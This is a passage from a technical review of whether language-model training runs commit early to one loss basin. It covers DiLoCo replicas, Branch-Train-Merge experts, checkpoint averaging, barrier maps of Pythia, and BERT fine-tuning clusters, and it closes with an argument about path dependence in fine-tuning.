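With 16 replicas, the 125-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 37.7 on web text, compared with 29.1 for ordinary training. For the 6.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 16.6 and 15.7. The gap in loss shrinks from 0.26 nats for the smaller model to 0.06 for the larger one, in line with the trend Charles and colleagues found.

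### Models that never rejoin

In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) train models separately for far longer. They first train one model on a mix of text, which they call the seed phase. They then make eight copies and train each independently on one kind of text, such as court opinions or scientific papers. At the end, these copies, called experts, can be used together by combining their predictions or averaging their weights.

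Without a seed phase, the experts shared only their random initial weights, and averaging the trained experts produced models with perplexities in the thousands, which means a loss of at least 6.9 nats. This failure came from the averaging and not from poor training, because combining the experts' predictions at 125 million parameters gave a perplexity of 20.8 across all the test texts, better than the 22.5 of an ordinary model with the same training budget.

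Averaging worked far better with a seed phase. Li and colleagues varied the length of this phase at two model sizes while holding the total number of training steps fixed. On kinds of text that no expert had trained on, the average of the 125-million-parameter models did best when the seed phase took up about 60% of training or more. For the 350-million-parameter models, the best length was about 40%. Shorter seed phases were enough on the experts' own kinds of text.

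Seed phases of 60% and 40% gave the best averages, but a shorter one may already put the experts in one basin, so these percentages don't establish when each model commits. They also don't establish that larger models commit earlier, because there were only two sizes and the models trained for different lengths, 80,000 and 32,000 steps. The learning rate fell steadily after warm-up, so experts that separate later may average well only because their weights can't move far. If it fell to zero, an expert that separates at 60% has only 17% of the run's summed learning rate left, and one that separates at 40% has 39%.

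The success of averaging also depends on how much weight each expert gets. The table gives perplexities on the kinds of text the experts were trained on, after a 50% seed phase.

| Parameters | Ordinary model | Equal average | Best single expert | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 19.9 | 47.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 19.9 | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| 750 million | 14.7 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 13.9 |
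| 1.3 billion | 14.2 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 13.4 |

The weighted average, which gives more weight to the experts that suit the text, was only slightly better than the best single expert. Equal averages, which are closer to a test of a shared basin, were worse than ordinary training at every size. This doesn't prove there was a barrier, because the mean loss of the eight experts on any one kind of text may still be higher than the loss of their average. An expert on court opinions, for example, will do badly on computer code. To check for a barrier, one would need the loss of every expert on the same text.

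Li and colleagues also trained a control group that suits the question better. After the same 50% seed phase, they divided all the text at random among eight copies, which makes the copies close to ordinary siblings. They used these copies to test how well combined predictions work. Averaging the copies' weights equally would show whether siblings that branch at the halfway point share a basin, without the complication of different kinds of text.

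### Why both results can be right

DiLoCo succeeds from random weights and Branch-Train-Merge fails from them, but the two experiments leave the models apart for very different lengths of time.

| Experiment | Start of separate training | Share of the run spent apart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues, $H=500$ | Random weights | 0.6% at a time | Perplexity about 0.1 higher than with a synchronized start |
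| Douillard and colleagues, $H=1{,}000$ | 27% of the run | 1.1% at a time | Loss 0.029 nats higher than with $H=50$ |
| He and colleagues, DiLoCo with $H=500$ | Random weights | 1% at a time | Loss 0.079 nats higher than ordinary training |
| Horoi and colleagues, DiLoCo with $H=240$ | Random weights | 3.5% at a time | Loss 0.058 nats higher than with $H=30$ |
| Li and colleagues, no seed phase | Random weights | 100% | Perplexity in the thousands |
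| Li and colleagues, half-length seed phase | 50% of the run | 50% | Equal averages worse than ordinary training, weighted averages better |

A DiLoCo run from random weights with $H=500$ amounts to 176 short sibling experiments in a row. Each starts from shared weights, lasts 0.6% of the run, and ends when the algorithm recombines the replicas. Its success shows that, for most of the run, replicas don't develop a barrier high enough to ruin their average within 500 steps. It doesn't show what would happen if they trained separately for the remaining tens of thousands of steps, so a model that never commits could still train well with DiLoCo.

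Branch-Train-Merge limits the commitment point from the other side. Without a seed phase, experts that share an initialization do not average well after training to the end on different kinds of text, so these models are not committed at initialization as LeNet was. But training on different kinds of text disturbs models much more than changing the order of the same text, so models that differ only in data order might still average well from an earlier point. For the same reason, a seed phase that is long enough for experts should also be long enough for these models, provided that both can move equally far from the shared weights. The Branch-Train-Merge results are compatible with a commitment point in the first few per cent of training, but the DiLoCo results do not establish one.

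### Measuring barriers before each average

Researchers could use a DiLoCo run to test for commitment directly by measuring the barriers between replicas just before each average. The replicas have all spent the same number of steps apart by then, and each round provides a new branch point. Researchers would evaluate the replicas, their plain average and the midpoints between pairs on the same held-out text before applying the outer optimizer. This keeps outer momentum from affecting the measurement itself, although momentum still shapes the path of the shared model.

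Eight replicas form 28 pairs, so each round needs 37 evaluations. For the 150-million-parameter model, using a million tokens per evaluation in all 176 rounds would add only about 0.6% to the training compute. The workers should receive random shares of the text, so that a barrier reflects data order and sampling rather than differences in subject matter.

At $H=500$, most of these barriers would probably be close to zero, so it is more informative to measure how they grow when the replicas train for longer without averaging. The researcher could copy the shared weights and the workers' optimizer states at steps 0, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, and let a pair of replicas continue from each point without averaging. Measuring the barrier after 500, 2,000 and 8,000 steps would give a growth curve for each starting point. Training all four pairs for 8,000 steps would take about 9% as much compute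 as the main run. The equal-room control matters here too, because the spread of replicas closely follows the learning rate in the *NoLoCo* results.

If the pair from step 0 reached a barrier of 2 nats after 8,000 steps while the pair from step 4,000 stayed below 0.02 nats, that would be good evidence that the model becomes much more stable within the first 5% of training. If the barriers from all four points grew at the same rate, that would mean DiLoCo works because it averages the replicas frequently, and that they are no more committed at step 16,000 than at the start.

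## What does averaging checkpoints from a single run show?

In DiLoCo, the replicas train on different text between averages. Most developers who average weights simply average several checkpoints from one ordinary run, which takes almost no extra compute and often improves the model. The improvement suggests that the checkpoints lie in the same basin, since averaging should fail if they don't. But it is weak evidence of early commitment, because the checkpoints all come from one path through weight space, with one data order.

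Every method computes $\bar\theta=\sum_i c_i\theta_i$, where $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ are the checkpoints from oldest to newest and the weights $c_i$ add up to 1. Three methods are common:

- A uniform average gives every checkpoint the same weight, $c_i=1/N$.
- A linearly weighted average uses $c_i=2i/(N(N+1))$. With ten checkpoints, the newest gets 18% of the weight and the oldest 2%.
- An exponential average updates a running value, $\bar\theta_i=\alpha\theta_i+(1-\alpha)\bar\theta_{i-1}$. With $\alpha=0.2$, the newest checkpoint gets 20% and the one before it 16%.

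### Why an average can beat every checkpoint in it

Imagine a model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the loss

$$L(x,y)=2.80+x^2+0.001\,(10-y)^2.$$

This is a long valley with steep sides in the $x$ direction and a floor that slopes gently down towards $y=10$. Training noise moves the run from side to side while the run slowly advances along the floor.

| Checkpoint | $x$ | $y$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
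| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.971 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 2 | 2.954 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 2.939 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 4 | 2.926 |
| Uniform average | 0 | 2.5 | 2.856 |

The average lies further back along the valley than the newest checkpoint, but its loss is lower because the sideways movements cancel.

As with replicas, the average of checkpoints in any bowl-shaped region is never worse than a typical checkpoint. Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) derive a similar result in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* and suggest that averaging works best when the checkpoints deviate from the optimum in opposing directions. Opposing deviations make the gain larger, but the average in a bowl has a lower loss than the checkpoints' mean loss even without them.

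A lower learning rate also reduces the sideways movement, so averaging and annealing do much the same job. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, make the connection exact for a recorded run. Let $d_i$ be the change in the weights between one checkpoint and the next. The uniform average of four checkpoints is then

$$\bar\theta=\theta_1+\tfrac34 d_1+\tfrac12 d_2+\tfrac14 d_3.$$

The equal average of four successive checkpoints is where the run would have ended if the learning rate had fallen to 75%, 50% and 25% of its original value over the three intervals between them and the updates had otherwise stayed the same. Weighting the checkpoints differently imitates other schedules. In a real run, the updates would have changed too, because the optimizer would have computed its gradients at different points.

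### Averaging in place of annealing

Averaging checkpoints imitates learning-rate decay well in practice. Tian and colleagues took a model with 16.3 billion parameters, of which 1.4 billion are active per token, after 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They trained one copy for 400 billion more tokens with a falling rate and another with the rate unchanged, then averaged checkpoints from the second. The averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks, and the decayed model scored 62.67. They also decayed the learning rate from five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens, and averaging, which takes less compute, gave similar results each time.

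However, the averaged model had a slightly higher loss than the annealed one (0.697 against 0.675), so better benchmark scores don't show that an average has a lower loss. Most work on checkpoint averaging reports benchmark scores, so it is weaker evidence about loss barriers than it appears.

The ByteDance experiments cover the widest range of sizes, with models of up to 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, averaging raised the score of a 100-billion-parameter model from 54.3 to 61.6 and that of a 13-billion-parameter model from 31.1 to 36.6. The ByteDance team also split the smaller model's run at 1.4 trillion tokens and trained two branches for another 250 billion tokens, one with a constant learning rate and one with annealing. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch outperformed both branches at first, and later performed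 about as well as the annealed one.

NVIDIA averaged checkpoints throughout the 25-trillion-token run described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), mainly to judge the 120-billion-parameter model's progress without running trial learning-rate decays. It saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens and averaged over windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, the best of the three averages scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint on 12 benchmarks. Picking the best of three inflates this gain a little, and the gain at any given point may come from the shortest window, which covers 0.5% of the run.

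The gap narrowed as NVIDIA lowered the learning rate over the last 5 trillion tokens, and had almost vanished by the end. We would expect this if averaging mainly removes noise that lowering the learning rate also removes. NVIDIA still chose an average of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens as the base model for post-training. Other developers average over much shorter spans. The base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) combines six checkpoints spanning only about 8 billion tokens.

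### Early averages can fail

The early failures of averaging matter more to the question of commitment than its later successes. When the ByteDance team tested uniform averages of the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints at 204 billion tokens, averages of checkpoints spaced 16 or 32 billion tokens apart did worse than the latest checkpoint, but averages with closer spacings did not. At that stage, averages that favoured recent checkpoints did best, and adding more checkpoints made the result worse. The differences between spacings gradually disappeared later in training.

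The ByteDance team attributes the failures to unstable weights from the start of training. In the average of ten checkpoints spaced 16 billion tokens apart, the oldest checkpoint comes from about 60 billion tokens. At 32-billion-token spacing, the team had only six checkpoints to average, and the oldest comes from about 44 billion. If the model changed basin somewhere between 60 and 132 billion tokens, both averages would mix checkpoints from two basins, while the averages with closer spacing would not.

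But the averages could also have failed without any barrier. Suppose the four checkpoints in the valley example lie further apart, at $y=-20$, $-12$, $-4$ and $4$. Their average, at $y=-8$, has a loss of 3.124, which is worse than the newest checkpoint's 2.926. The valley is a perfect bowl, so it has no barrier. The average is worse only because it lags behind a run that is still improving quickly. Its loss is still lower than the four checkpoints' mean loss of 3.294.

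A comparison with the latest checkpoint therefore can't reveal a barrier early in training. The average with 16-billion-token spacing is centred on about 132 billion tokens, so it is fairer to compare it with the single checkpoint nearest to that point. If the average had the lower loss, lag would be enough to explain the failure. If the average had a higher loss than the mean loss of the ten checkpoints in it, those checkpoints would not all lie in one bowl. ByteDance could make both comparisons with the weights it already has.

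*Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training* (Sanyal, Neerkaje and colleagues, 2023) gives the best sign that some of the early trouble is real. The paper averaged the five most recent checkpoints of Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For Pythia-1B at step 48,000, this lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 19.33 to 18.34. Before about step 8,000, or 6% of the run, averaging did not reliably help. The paper also measured perplexity along the straight lines between pairs of checkpoints and found a barrier between steps 2,000 and 20,000, but none between the later pairs it tested.

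This is direct evidence that Pythia-1B was not yet in the same straight-line region at step 2,000 as at step 20,000. But it comes from one model and a handful of checkpoint pairs, with only four blends tested between each pair. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that the model becomes linearly connected early and stays so until the end of training, but they tested too few pairs to show this.

### How far apart can the checkpoints be?

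If a model commits to its final solution 3% of the way through its run, the checkpoint at that point and the final one should be in the same basin, even though 97% of the training lies between them. The published averages use checkpoints that are much closer together.

| Model | Stretch averaged | Share of training so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 13 billion parameters | 72 billion tokens | 35% | No worse than the latest checkpoint |
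| ByteDance, 13 billion parameters | 144 and 160 billion tokens | 71% and 78% | Worse than the latest checkpoint |
| Pythia-1B at step 48,000 | 4,000 steps | 8% | Lower perplexity than the latest checkpoint |
| WSM model at 2 trillion tokens | 100 billion tokens | 5% | Close to a real decay |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 500 billion tokens | 2% | Chosen for post-training |

Longer averages can fail late in training too. *QAM* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) averaged public checkpoints from two models training at a constant learning rate. The longest stretches covered 1.4 trillion tokens for a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.56 trillion for a 9-billion-parameter one, or 13% and 10% of the steps each model had taken. *QAM* compared WSM's averaging weights with its own, which give the checkpoints the same average age but concentrate on the middle of the stretch.

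On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the WSM averages over the longest stretches scored 9 to 11 points lower than the concentrated ones for the smaller model and 33 to 36 points lower for the larger. Part of the larger model's gap came from a failure to generate proper answers. Lag can't explain the gaps, because the checkpoints in both kinds of average have the same mean age. If the run had moved in a straight line, the two averages would have been almost the same. The path must therefore bend enough within a tenth of the run for a broad average to lose an ability. Most other scores for the larger model changed little, however.

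The better results don't show that the long stretch lies in one basin. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the concentrated version of a uniform average puts nearly all its weight on about ten of the 40 checkpoints, which cover roughly 400 billion tokens.

### Do averaged models move in one direction?

*Extra-Merge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the shape of the path late in training, using models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters. When the researchers blended neighbouring checkpoints of the smallest model, saved 500 steps apart, the midpoint had a lower loss than either checkpoint, as in the valley example. When they instead blended neighbouring averages of eight checkpoints each, the loss fell steadily from the older average to the newer one.

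They also took five consecutive averages and found that a single direction accounted for more than 94% of the variation among them. They interpret this as movement along the floor of a valley. But consecutive averages share seven of their eight checkpoints, and this overlap alone can make them line up. If each checkpoint differed from the last by an independent random step in a very high-dimensional space, one direction would still account for about 96% of the variation among five such averages. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence of a straight valley.

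Zhou, Wang and colleagues' extrapolation experiment is more convincing. They moved the weights past the newest average, in the direction the averages had been moving, and found models with lower loss without further training. With Pythia-12B checkpoints from steps 130,000 to 140,000, ordinary averaging raised the mean score on four benchmarks from 56.9 to 57.1, and extrapolating raised it to 57.5. This suggests that near the end of a run there is a steady direction in which loss falls. Knowing whether sibling runs move in the same direction would be more relevant to commitment, and anyone with two sibling runs could check by comparing their averages.

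### Why one path can't settle the question

Successful averaging shows that the checkpoints used, all from one run, lie in a common low-loss region. It doesn't show that a sibling run with a different data order would end in that region. Even if loss stayed low along a straight line from an early checkpoint to the final model, two runs branched from that checkpoint could still finish in different basins.

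Suppose the loss is $L(x,y)=2.80+x^2y^2$, which is lowest everywhere on the two axes, and two sibling runs branch at the origin and end at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The loss is flat along the straight line from each endpoint back to the origin, so averages along either line would have the minimum loss of 2.80. But the midpoint between the two endpoints is $(1,1)$, where the loss is 3.80, so there is a barrier of 1 nat between the siblings. Averaging checkpoints from only one of the runs would not show that the valley forks at the origin.

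Wang and colleagues prove a related limit for changes in the learning rate. They construct two loss functions that give exactly the same checkpoints, gradients and losses under ordinary gradient descent, but different endpoints once the learning rate falls. Both functions are simple bowls and the endpoints differ only slightly, so the proof doesn't cover separate basins. But the underlying reason also applies to data order, because a saved run records updates only at the points it visited, and a sibling run would visit other points.

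Successful averaging also does not mean that the model's behaviour has settled. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tracked a 13-billion-parameter model's answers to individual questions during training. Many answers kept switching between right and wrong long after the early part of training. Averaging made the answers steadier and slightly raised the overall score, so the checkpoints were close enough to average well even though they disagreed on particular questions. Larger models were not consistently steadier.

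### A barrier map of a public run

The scattered results would be easier to interpret if someone measured the barrier between every pair of checkpoints in a public suite. For steps $s<t$, the map is

$$M(s,t)=B(\theta_s,\theta_t),$$

with the barrier $B$ defined as before. It needs no training. With 25 Pythia-1B checkpoints there are 300 pairs, and evaluating nine blends of each on a million tokens would take about four H100-hours at 40% utilization. All 154 checkpoints would take about 150. The same 25 steps of Pythia-12B would need fewer than 50.

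If the model commits early, the barrier should be close to zero between any two checkpoints after some early step, however far apart they are. If the model instead keeps moving into new regions, the barrier should be close to zero only between nearby checkpoints. The table shows both patterns with invented barriers in nats.

| Pair of steps | Run settles by step 4,000 | Run keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
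| 1,000 and 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 and 16,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 and 143,000 | 0.01 | 1.20 |
| 16,000 and 143,000 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 64,000 and 143,000 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

It is most informative to average an early checkpoint with the final one. Averaging two checkpoints from near the end of training provides little evidence, because Pythia's falling learning rate keeps them close together whether or not the model has committed to a solution.

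Training noise can hide small barriers. If independent noise adds 0.05 nats to the loss of each of two checkpoints, it adds only about 0.025 at their midpoint. That difference of about 0.025 nats is enough to hide a real barrier of 0.02. Briefly annealing every checkpoint before the comparison would largely solve the problem. Averaging each checkpoint with a few close neighbours could substitute for annealing and would take less compute.

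The earliest checkpoints need a second measure, because the barrier can be positive even when the loss falls along the whole line. If the loss is 4.0 at one end, 3.6 in the middle and 2.6 at the other end, the barrier is 0.3 nats. The map should therefore also record how far the loss rises above the worse end, which is zero in this example.

Single checkpoints can also mislead. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes an anomaly near step 116,000 of Pythia-1B in the weights that turn its internal representation into token predictions. It also describes how these weights reorganize between about steps 512 and 1,600, when Pythia has few checkpoints. The early release of OLMo-2 1B provides a second run to compare, with 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps over the first 76 billion tokens (*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, 2026).

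Even a map that matched the first pattern perfectly would be weak evidence of commitment, because it would not show a fork like the one in the $x^2y^2$ example. A map that matched the second pattern would not rule out commitment, because the valley might bend without forking, and every sibling would then follow the same bend and finish in the same place.

Researchers could make the map more useful by calibrating it against real siblings. Pythia-160M is small enough to train siblings from several of its ten trunks. If the step at which each trunk's map flattens matched the commitment point of its siblings, the map would give a reasonable first estimate of that point for models whose siblings are too expensive to train. Otherwise, the map would only help researchers choose where to branch.

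## Do fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model end in the same basin?

Fine-tuning can serve as a sibling experiment that takes little compute, with all of pretraining as the trunk. Researchers copy one finished model and train the copies on a small labelled dataset, each with different training noise. The BERT runs described below took about five GPU-hours each on older Nvidia cards, while a sibling of Pythia-410M can need 520 hours on a much faster H100. With runs this short, a study can include a hundred siblings instead of two or three.

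The results bear only indirectly on pretraining, because the loss changes at the branch point. BERT is pretrained to guess hidden words and then fine-tuned on a task such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The two losses define different landscapes over the same weights, so a model in the middle of a basin in one may sit on a ridge in the other. Researchers also usually give the model a new output layer, called a classification head, with random initial weights, so siblings can differ in their heads as well as in their data order.

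Work on image models suggested that all fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model would stay in one basin. Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) found no barriers between image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but found them between classifiers trained from scratch, even from identical random weights. Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models also worked well for images but less well for text classifiers, an early sign that language models might behave differently.

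### Two groups of BERT models

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared copies of one BERT model fine-tuned on three tasks: 100 on MNLI (whether one sentence implies another), 100 on QQP (whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing) and 48 on CoLA (whether a sentence is acceptable English). For each pair of models, the paper measured the loss on 512 examples at eleven points along the straight line between their weights.

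Some pairs of MNLI models had no barrier between them and others had a large one. The difference followed the models' scores on HANS, a diagnostic set. A model can do well on MNLI by checking whether the two sentences use the same words. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat", and a model that relies on shared words will accept both. HANS tests models on pairs like the second, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The five models with the best HANS scores connected well to one another, and so did the five with the worst. Lines between the two groups crossed a barrier, even though the loss was measured on ordinary MNLI examples.

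To sort all the models into groups, Juneja and colleagues needed a more sensitive measure than the barrier. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on a line is 0.50, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50. No blend is worse than the two ends, so the barrier is zero, yet there is a hump of 0.10 between two low points. This can happen because blends of fine-tuned models often have a lower loss than the models themselves. The convexity gap is the largest barrier on any part of the line:

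$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{0\le\beta,\gamma\le1} B\big(\gamma\theta_1+(1-\gamma)\theta_2,\;\beta\theta_1+(1-\beta)\theta_2\big),$$

where $B$ is the barrier defined at the start of this report. In the example, the gap is 0.10.

They then ran a standard clustering method on the convexity gaps, using only the loss on the task's own validation examples. The MNLI models fell into a large cluster and a small one of 12. The table gives each cluster's average scores. PAWS-QQP contains question pairs with rearranged words, and the second CoLA set contains sentences from linguistics papers that the training data does not cover.

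| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, word-overlap pairs (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP (F1 score) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP (F1 score) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA (correlation with the true labels) | 0.601 | 0.600 (one model) |
| CoLA, new sources (same measure) | 0.537 | 0.576 (one model) |

The HANS scores cover only pairs where the right answer is "no", so a coin toss would score 50%. Models in both MNLI clusters usually use the shortcut and answer wrongly, and those in the smaller cluster almost always do. The larger cluster tends to do worse, however, on pairs in which the second sentence is a complete clause of the first, as in "If the dog barked, the cat ran away" and "The dog barked". Juneja and colleagues infer that the larger cluster relies on sentence structure, while the smaller one treats a sentence as an unordered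 set of words. These descriptions are approximate, because a model that only checked for shared words would get the clause pairs wrong too.

Sharing a basin narrows down how a model generalizes but doesn't fully determine it, since HANS scores within the larger cluster have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Differences in the order of units don't seem to explain the barriers. Juneja and colleagues searched for the best reordering within each attention head and found that it was the original order. They did not try learned rotations like those Li and Shen later used to lower barriers between Pythia models.

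During fine-tuning, QQP models near the boundary between the clusters sometimes drifted from the smaller cluster to the larger one, while models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. This is the closest the study comes to observing commitment, and it suggests that researchers could predict a model's final strategy before training ends. However, the learning rate falls during BERT fine-tuning, so runs would settle late in training anyway. Making ten copies of a QQP run a third of the way through and finishing each with a different data order would be a better test, and would take only about 33 GPU-hours.

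### Different rules or just worse models?

The models in the smaller MNLI and QQP clusters also do slightly worse on the task they were fine-tuned on, so their poor diagnostic scores may be a side effect of less successful training. Juneja and colleagues reject this explanation for MNLI because even the best HANS score in the smaller cluster is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average, while its best MNLI score is only 1.0 below.

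That comparison depends on the choice of statistic. The gap between the two clusters' averages is 2.5 standard deviations on MNLI and 1.9 on HANS, which reverses the order. On QQP, the clusters differ more on the task than on the diagnostic set by either statistic (7.0 against 2.4 standard deviations for the averages). Juneja and colleagues concede that word rearrangement may not correctly describe what separates the QQP clusters. However, they measured task scores and convexity gaps on the same validation set, which could exaggerate the link between the two.

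The MNLI result still looks like a difference in rules. A drop of half a percentage point on MNLI accompanies a drop of 20 points on HANS, and the cluster that is worse overall does better on the clause pairs, which a general lack of quality would not explain. The CoLA outlier also suggests a difference in rules, since it matches the other models on familiar sources and beats their average by 2.6 standard deviations on new ones, but it is a single model. The evidence that different basins correspond to different rules is fairly good for MNLI and weak for the other two tasks.

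The randomly initialized head also affects where runs end up. When Juneja and colleagues trained the head alone first and then the whole network, the convexity gaps shrank and the strong clustering disappeared. Training only the head is a convex problem, so every run starts the second stage from nearly the same place. Much of the split may therefore come from the first steps of fine-tuning, when a random head causes large, arbitrary changes to the pretrained weights. Pretraining siblings that branch from a checkpoint keep their output layer, so they avoid this disruption.

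### Do decoder-only models split in the same way?

BERT reads a whole sentence at once, while most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they read from left to right and predict the next token. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment, with a hundred fine-tuning runs, clustering and a diagnostic set, on a decoder-only model. Existing studies each cover part of it.

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) measured the loss on straight lines from pretrained models to their post-trained versions. For Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, the loss fell steadily from the post-trained model to the base model, by a total of 0.04 to 0.09 nats. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, interpolating only the last block of layers produced a barrier of about 2.76 nats. Versions of Qwen2.5 further pretrained on code or mathematics had also left the low-loss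 neighbourhood of the base model.

Each of these lines runs from a parent to its child. Two siblings can both have smooth lines to their parent and still have a barrier between them, as in the forked valley of the previous section, so the smooth lines don't rule out clusters like BERT's.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model, using 18 recent language models. They froze each model's weights and trained only one added vector per layer to produce a behaviour, such as answering in French or in bullet points. They blended vectors trained from different seeds and measured how well the model kept to the behaviour. Across 369 lines between pairs of vectors, the worst blend on each line kept a median of 100% of the gain, even though some pairs pointed in quite different directions. In a similar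 test on rule-following tasks, blending with a random vector of the same size kept none of the gain. But a constant vector leaves little room for competing solutions, and there aren't two plausible rules for answering in French, as there are for MNLI.

A smaller piece of evidence comes from Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*. They replaced one feedforward layer of GPT-2 with a randomly initialized mixture of experts and trained only the new weights, from three seeds. After they matched up the experts and their units across models, loss was low along the straight lines between the models' weights. The rest of the network was frozen, and therefore identical in all three models, which would have helped keep them compatible.

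The choice of pretrained model may determine whether fine-tuning noise matters. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) studied 278 small transformers that had learned geometric relations between cities and differed only in their pretraining seeds. It fine-tuned them on a new task about angles, using cities from one region at a time, and then tested them on mixes of cities from different regions. Test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although all the pretraining losses were within a 5% band.

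Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the models with fourteen data orders each. Some models generalized well and others badly whatever the order, and only borderline models varied much. BERT could be a borderline case for MNLI, able to learn either rule easily. The 25 MultiBERTs would allow a test. If BERT is borderline, the share of fine-tuned models that rely on word overlap should vary widely from one pretraining seed to another. Yang and Park did not measure barriers, so their results concern only behaviour.

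### Does longer pretraining make fine-tuning more stable?

If pretraining gradually commits a model to one solution, we might expect fine-tuned copies of later checkpoints to stay closer together. Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) were the first to check this, in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, and they found this pattern. They retrained RoBERTa-base, which has BERT's architecture and an improved training recipe, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they fine-tuned two copies on MNLI with different initializations of the trainable weights. Accuracy dropped between copies of the earliest checkpoints, but not between copies of any checkpoint after step 6,250. By that step the model had processed 12.8 million sequences, about 5% as many as the original BERT.

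They also fine-tuned T5, another pretrained language model, on MNLI and on a reading-comprehension task. Copies with different data orders or slightly different starting weights connected well. Copies trained on separate halves of the MNLI data also connected well, so the connection doesn't depend on memorizing the same examples. Adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model, connected poorly when their initial weights differed.

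Qin and colleagues set no threshold for a good connection, and they repeated each experiment only three times, which is too few to reliably find a minority cluster. If 12 of 100 models were in the minority cluster, as in the BERT study, a random pair would include one model from each cluster 21% of the time, so three separate pairs would all miss the split about half the time. Their result shows that the typical barrier disappears early in pretraining, but it doesn't rule out a few copies still ending in a different basin.

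Kwok and colleagues found the opposite trend in some cases in their spawn-and-perturb study, where two copies differ only by one small disturbance. They fine-tuned MultiBERT checkpoints from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 on five tasks. On QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (a small set of sentence pairs like MNLI's), the final checkpoint had the largest barriers. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B on GSM8K after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and again longer pretraining could make the copies less stable. But for ResNet-50s transferred from one small image dataset to another, later checkpoints had barriers close to zero except under the largest disturbances.

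Kwok and colleagues suggest that the late language models were brittle because they had overfitted to their pretraining text. They cite the final MultiBERT's accuracy before any fine-tuning, which was 44% on QNLI and 47% on RTE, compared with 52% to 54% for earlier checkpoints. But a model with an untrained head can only guess, and all these scores are near the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate on all five tasks, with 91% on QNLI compared with 84% for the earliest one. These scores don't support overfitting, though it remains possible because the MultiBERTs saw their training text about 100 times.

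Two other explanations seem at least as likely. First, a better-trained model represents more features that could solve the task, so its copies have more ways to differ, while the early checkpoint may have only one workable approach. Second, the models from later checkpoints may have reached a lower training loss, which makes the same peak loss between them count as a larger barrier. This second effect could add no more than about 0.2 nats, because all the MultiBERT runs were meant to finish with a training loss below 0.2 nats. Testing the copies on a diagnostic set like HANS would help separate the explanations, because only under the first would we expect copies of later checkpoints to follow more varied rules.

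The two studies may not conflict, because stability could rise early in pretraining and fall again much later. The latest checkpoint that Qin and colleagues describe is from step 60,000. If the MultiBERTs used BERT's usual batch of 256 sequences, that checkpoint had been trained on only about a quarter as much text as the final MultiBERT. No single study has tested enough checkpoints to show this rise and fall, and Kwok and colleagues averaged only two runs per setting.

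### The argument from path dependence

A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, draws a broader conclusion from the earlier results. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* calls a training process path dependent if details such as data order or initialization change the outcome. The argument runs as follows:

1. Fine-tuned models with a low-loss line between them tend to use similar mechanisms and to generalize alike.
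2. Copies of BERT, which stopped training well short of convergence, are often disconnected. Copies of RoBERTa and T5, which trained for longer, are connected.
3. The largest language models see most of their text once, so they too stop far from convergence.
4. Fine-tuning them is therefore probably path dependent, and different runs will generalize differently on unfamiliar inputs.

The proposed mechanism is that long pretraining makes one set of features stand out as the most useful, so every fine-tuning run ends up using it. The post gives an example from OpenAI's summarization work, in which researchers trained reward models (models that score a language model's answers) from 3 to 10 seeds and kept the best.

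If the argument is right, developers can't tell from the training process alone how a fine-tuned model will generalize, and may have to inspect its internals. Longer pretraining would make the outcome more predictable, but that outcome could be bad and harder to change. Variety between runs would also be useful, because developers could train several models and reject those that fail inspection.

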